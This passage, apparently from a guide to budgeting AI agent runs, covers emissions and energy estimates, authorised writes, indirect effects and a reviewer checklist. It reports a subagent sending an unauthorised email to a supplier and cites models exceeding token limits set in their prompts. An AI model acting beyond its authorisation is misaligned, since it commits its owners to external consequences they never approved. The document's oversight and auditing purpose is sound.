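| Facility, hardware and building | no figure | 35 |
| The same, plus final training runs divided by computing work | no figure | 38 |
| The same, plus final training runs divided by tokens | no figure | 53 |
| Facility, hardware and building, plus all model development | 165 (operation and development only) | 81 |
| Facility, hardware, building, training divided by tokens, and the market report | no figure | about 730 |

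Including the report changes the emissions total the most, by a factor of about 14. The choice between the two training keys changes it by less than half.

The energy estimate depends more on the weight given to cached text than on where the boundary is drawn. Cached text accounts for 72 percent of the 70 Wh at a weight of 0.05, but that weight is uncertain. Llopis-Garcia considers any weight from 0.02 to 0.10 possible, which gives a total of roughly 40 to 120 Wh.

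Other models give much higher figures. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate the energy of re-reading cached text from its length multiplied by the number of tokens the model writes, because the model reads the cached text again for each new token. By their estimate, a typical call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 153,000 cached tokens takes 11.5 Wh. It would take 0.66 Wh if re-reading cached text used no energy, and 30.1 Wh if the model had to process all of it as new. For the shorter calls in the supplier task, these figures scale to roughly 390, 75 and 1,100 Wh. Bahi's database also lists factors by the analyst Simon Couch of 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 per million new tokens read and 39 per million cached tokens read. These factors give 386 Wh for the same task.

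The two results near 390 Wh are weak evidence, because Couch's factors come from other estimates and nobody has checked Vartziotis and colleagues' model against metered energy for such long conversations. But published figures for single queries were also several times higher than Llopis-Garcia's for mid-sized models, so 70 Wh is probably too low. An owner who reports only the 70 Wh figure should at least state the weight used to calculate it.

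The choice of model comes next. Processing the same tokens with one of the largest models would take 260 Wh by Llopis-Garcia's factors. The owner can choose a different model and reduce re-reading. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each of the engineer's tasks in a new conversation would have cut energy use by up to 61 percent. The real saving would be smaller, since an agent that starts afresh may have to look things up again.

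### One write too many

The authorisation set for the task has three entries, and each permits one write:

- The lead agent may buy the named market report for at most $8.
- The lead agent may save it in the project folder.
- The lead agent may email the recommendation to the purchasing manager.

The sample log† contains four writes.

| Agent | Write | Visible outside the company | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|
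| Lead agent | Buys the market report for $8 | Yes | Yes |
| Lead agent | Saves the report in the project folder | No | Yes |
| Price subagent | Emails Supplier C to ask for a volume discount | Yes | No |
| Lead agent | Emails the recommendation to the manager | No | Yes |

After removing the three permitted writes, only the email to Supplier C remains. The run met its goal, since the manager has a complete recommendation, and its $11.17 cost was within the spending cap. The email, at 300 tokens†, cost less than half a cent to write, but Supplier C now knows that the company is looking, and it may expect an answer.

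This is an ordinary mistake. Unrequested email replies were among the most frequent unauthorised writes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. If the owner would have approved the email, the fix is to add it to the list before the next run.

The owner has to combine the logs of all three agents to find the write, because the lead agent's log may not include the subagent's actions. It would be better to prevent the write by giving the email tool only to the lead agent and having the software refuse any recipient except the manager. Refused attempts then need their own log, because a check of successful writes would miss them.

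### Where the account stops

For indirect effects, the owner stops at the first free choice by somebody outside the task, unless an agent asked for that choice.

The recommendation asks the manager to choose a supplier, so the account includes the resulting order and the current supplier's loss of the business. An order worth $50,000 a year† would be over 4,000 times what the agents spent, and the $20 cap doesn't limit it. The owner is protected because the agent can't place the order itself. Supplier C's reply to the unauthorised email also counts, because the subagent requested it.

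The account leaves out four effects, each of which depends on somebody else's decision:

- The current supplier may cut jobs or lower its prices for other customers.
- The new supplier may expand, or make its other customers wait longer.
- The report's seller may commission more reports.
- The company may start comparing suppliers for everything it buys, because a comparison now costs $11.

The last is a rebound effect, which the company could limit with a monthly cap. The owner lists the other three without numbers, because nobody could estimate them from the records of one run and any number would seem more precise than it is.

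### A checklist for the reviewer

Software can enforce this budget's limits on money, tokens and writes while the agents run. Stating the limits in the agents' instructions isn't enough. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight token limits that appeared only in their prompts.

The owner can't measure energy use directly, but the token limit is a rough substitute. At the sample run's token mix, 17 million tokens correspond to about 200 Wh by Llopis-Garcia's factors, and considerably more by the others.

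| Line | What it must state | Sign that it has gone wrong | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and unit | The decision the figure is for, and what counts as one finished task | Runs stay within budget, but people reject the results | Set before the run, reported afterwards |
| Boundary | What is included and left out, and who agreed to it | Costs fall just after work moves to a paid tool or a person | Set before the run, reported afterwards |
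| Money | The cap, every grant, the largest possible call and the reserve | Grants and reserve exceed the cap, or the invoice exceeds the log | Enforced during the run |
| Tokens | New, cached and written tokens for each agent | A subagent's total is no larger than its last call | Enforced during the run |
| Energy | The model, the weight for cached text and the parts of the facility covered | The estimate stays the same when the amount of cached text doubles | Reported afterwards |
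| Hardware and training | The allocation key and the forecast of use | The key changes between reports, or the total includes both final training runs and all development | Reported afterwards |
| Omitted inputs | An estimate or an explained zero for everything without a meter | A paid service appears as zero with no explanation | Reported afterwards |
| Writes | The agent, tool, action, object, recipient and maximum number | An entry such as "send emails" names no recipient, or the log covers only the lead agent | Enforced during the run |
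| Indirect effects | The stopping rule and the main effects it leaves out | Someone changes the rule after seeing the result, or another agent carries out the harmful step | Rule set before the run, effects reported afterwards |
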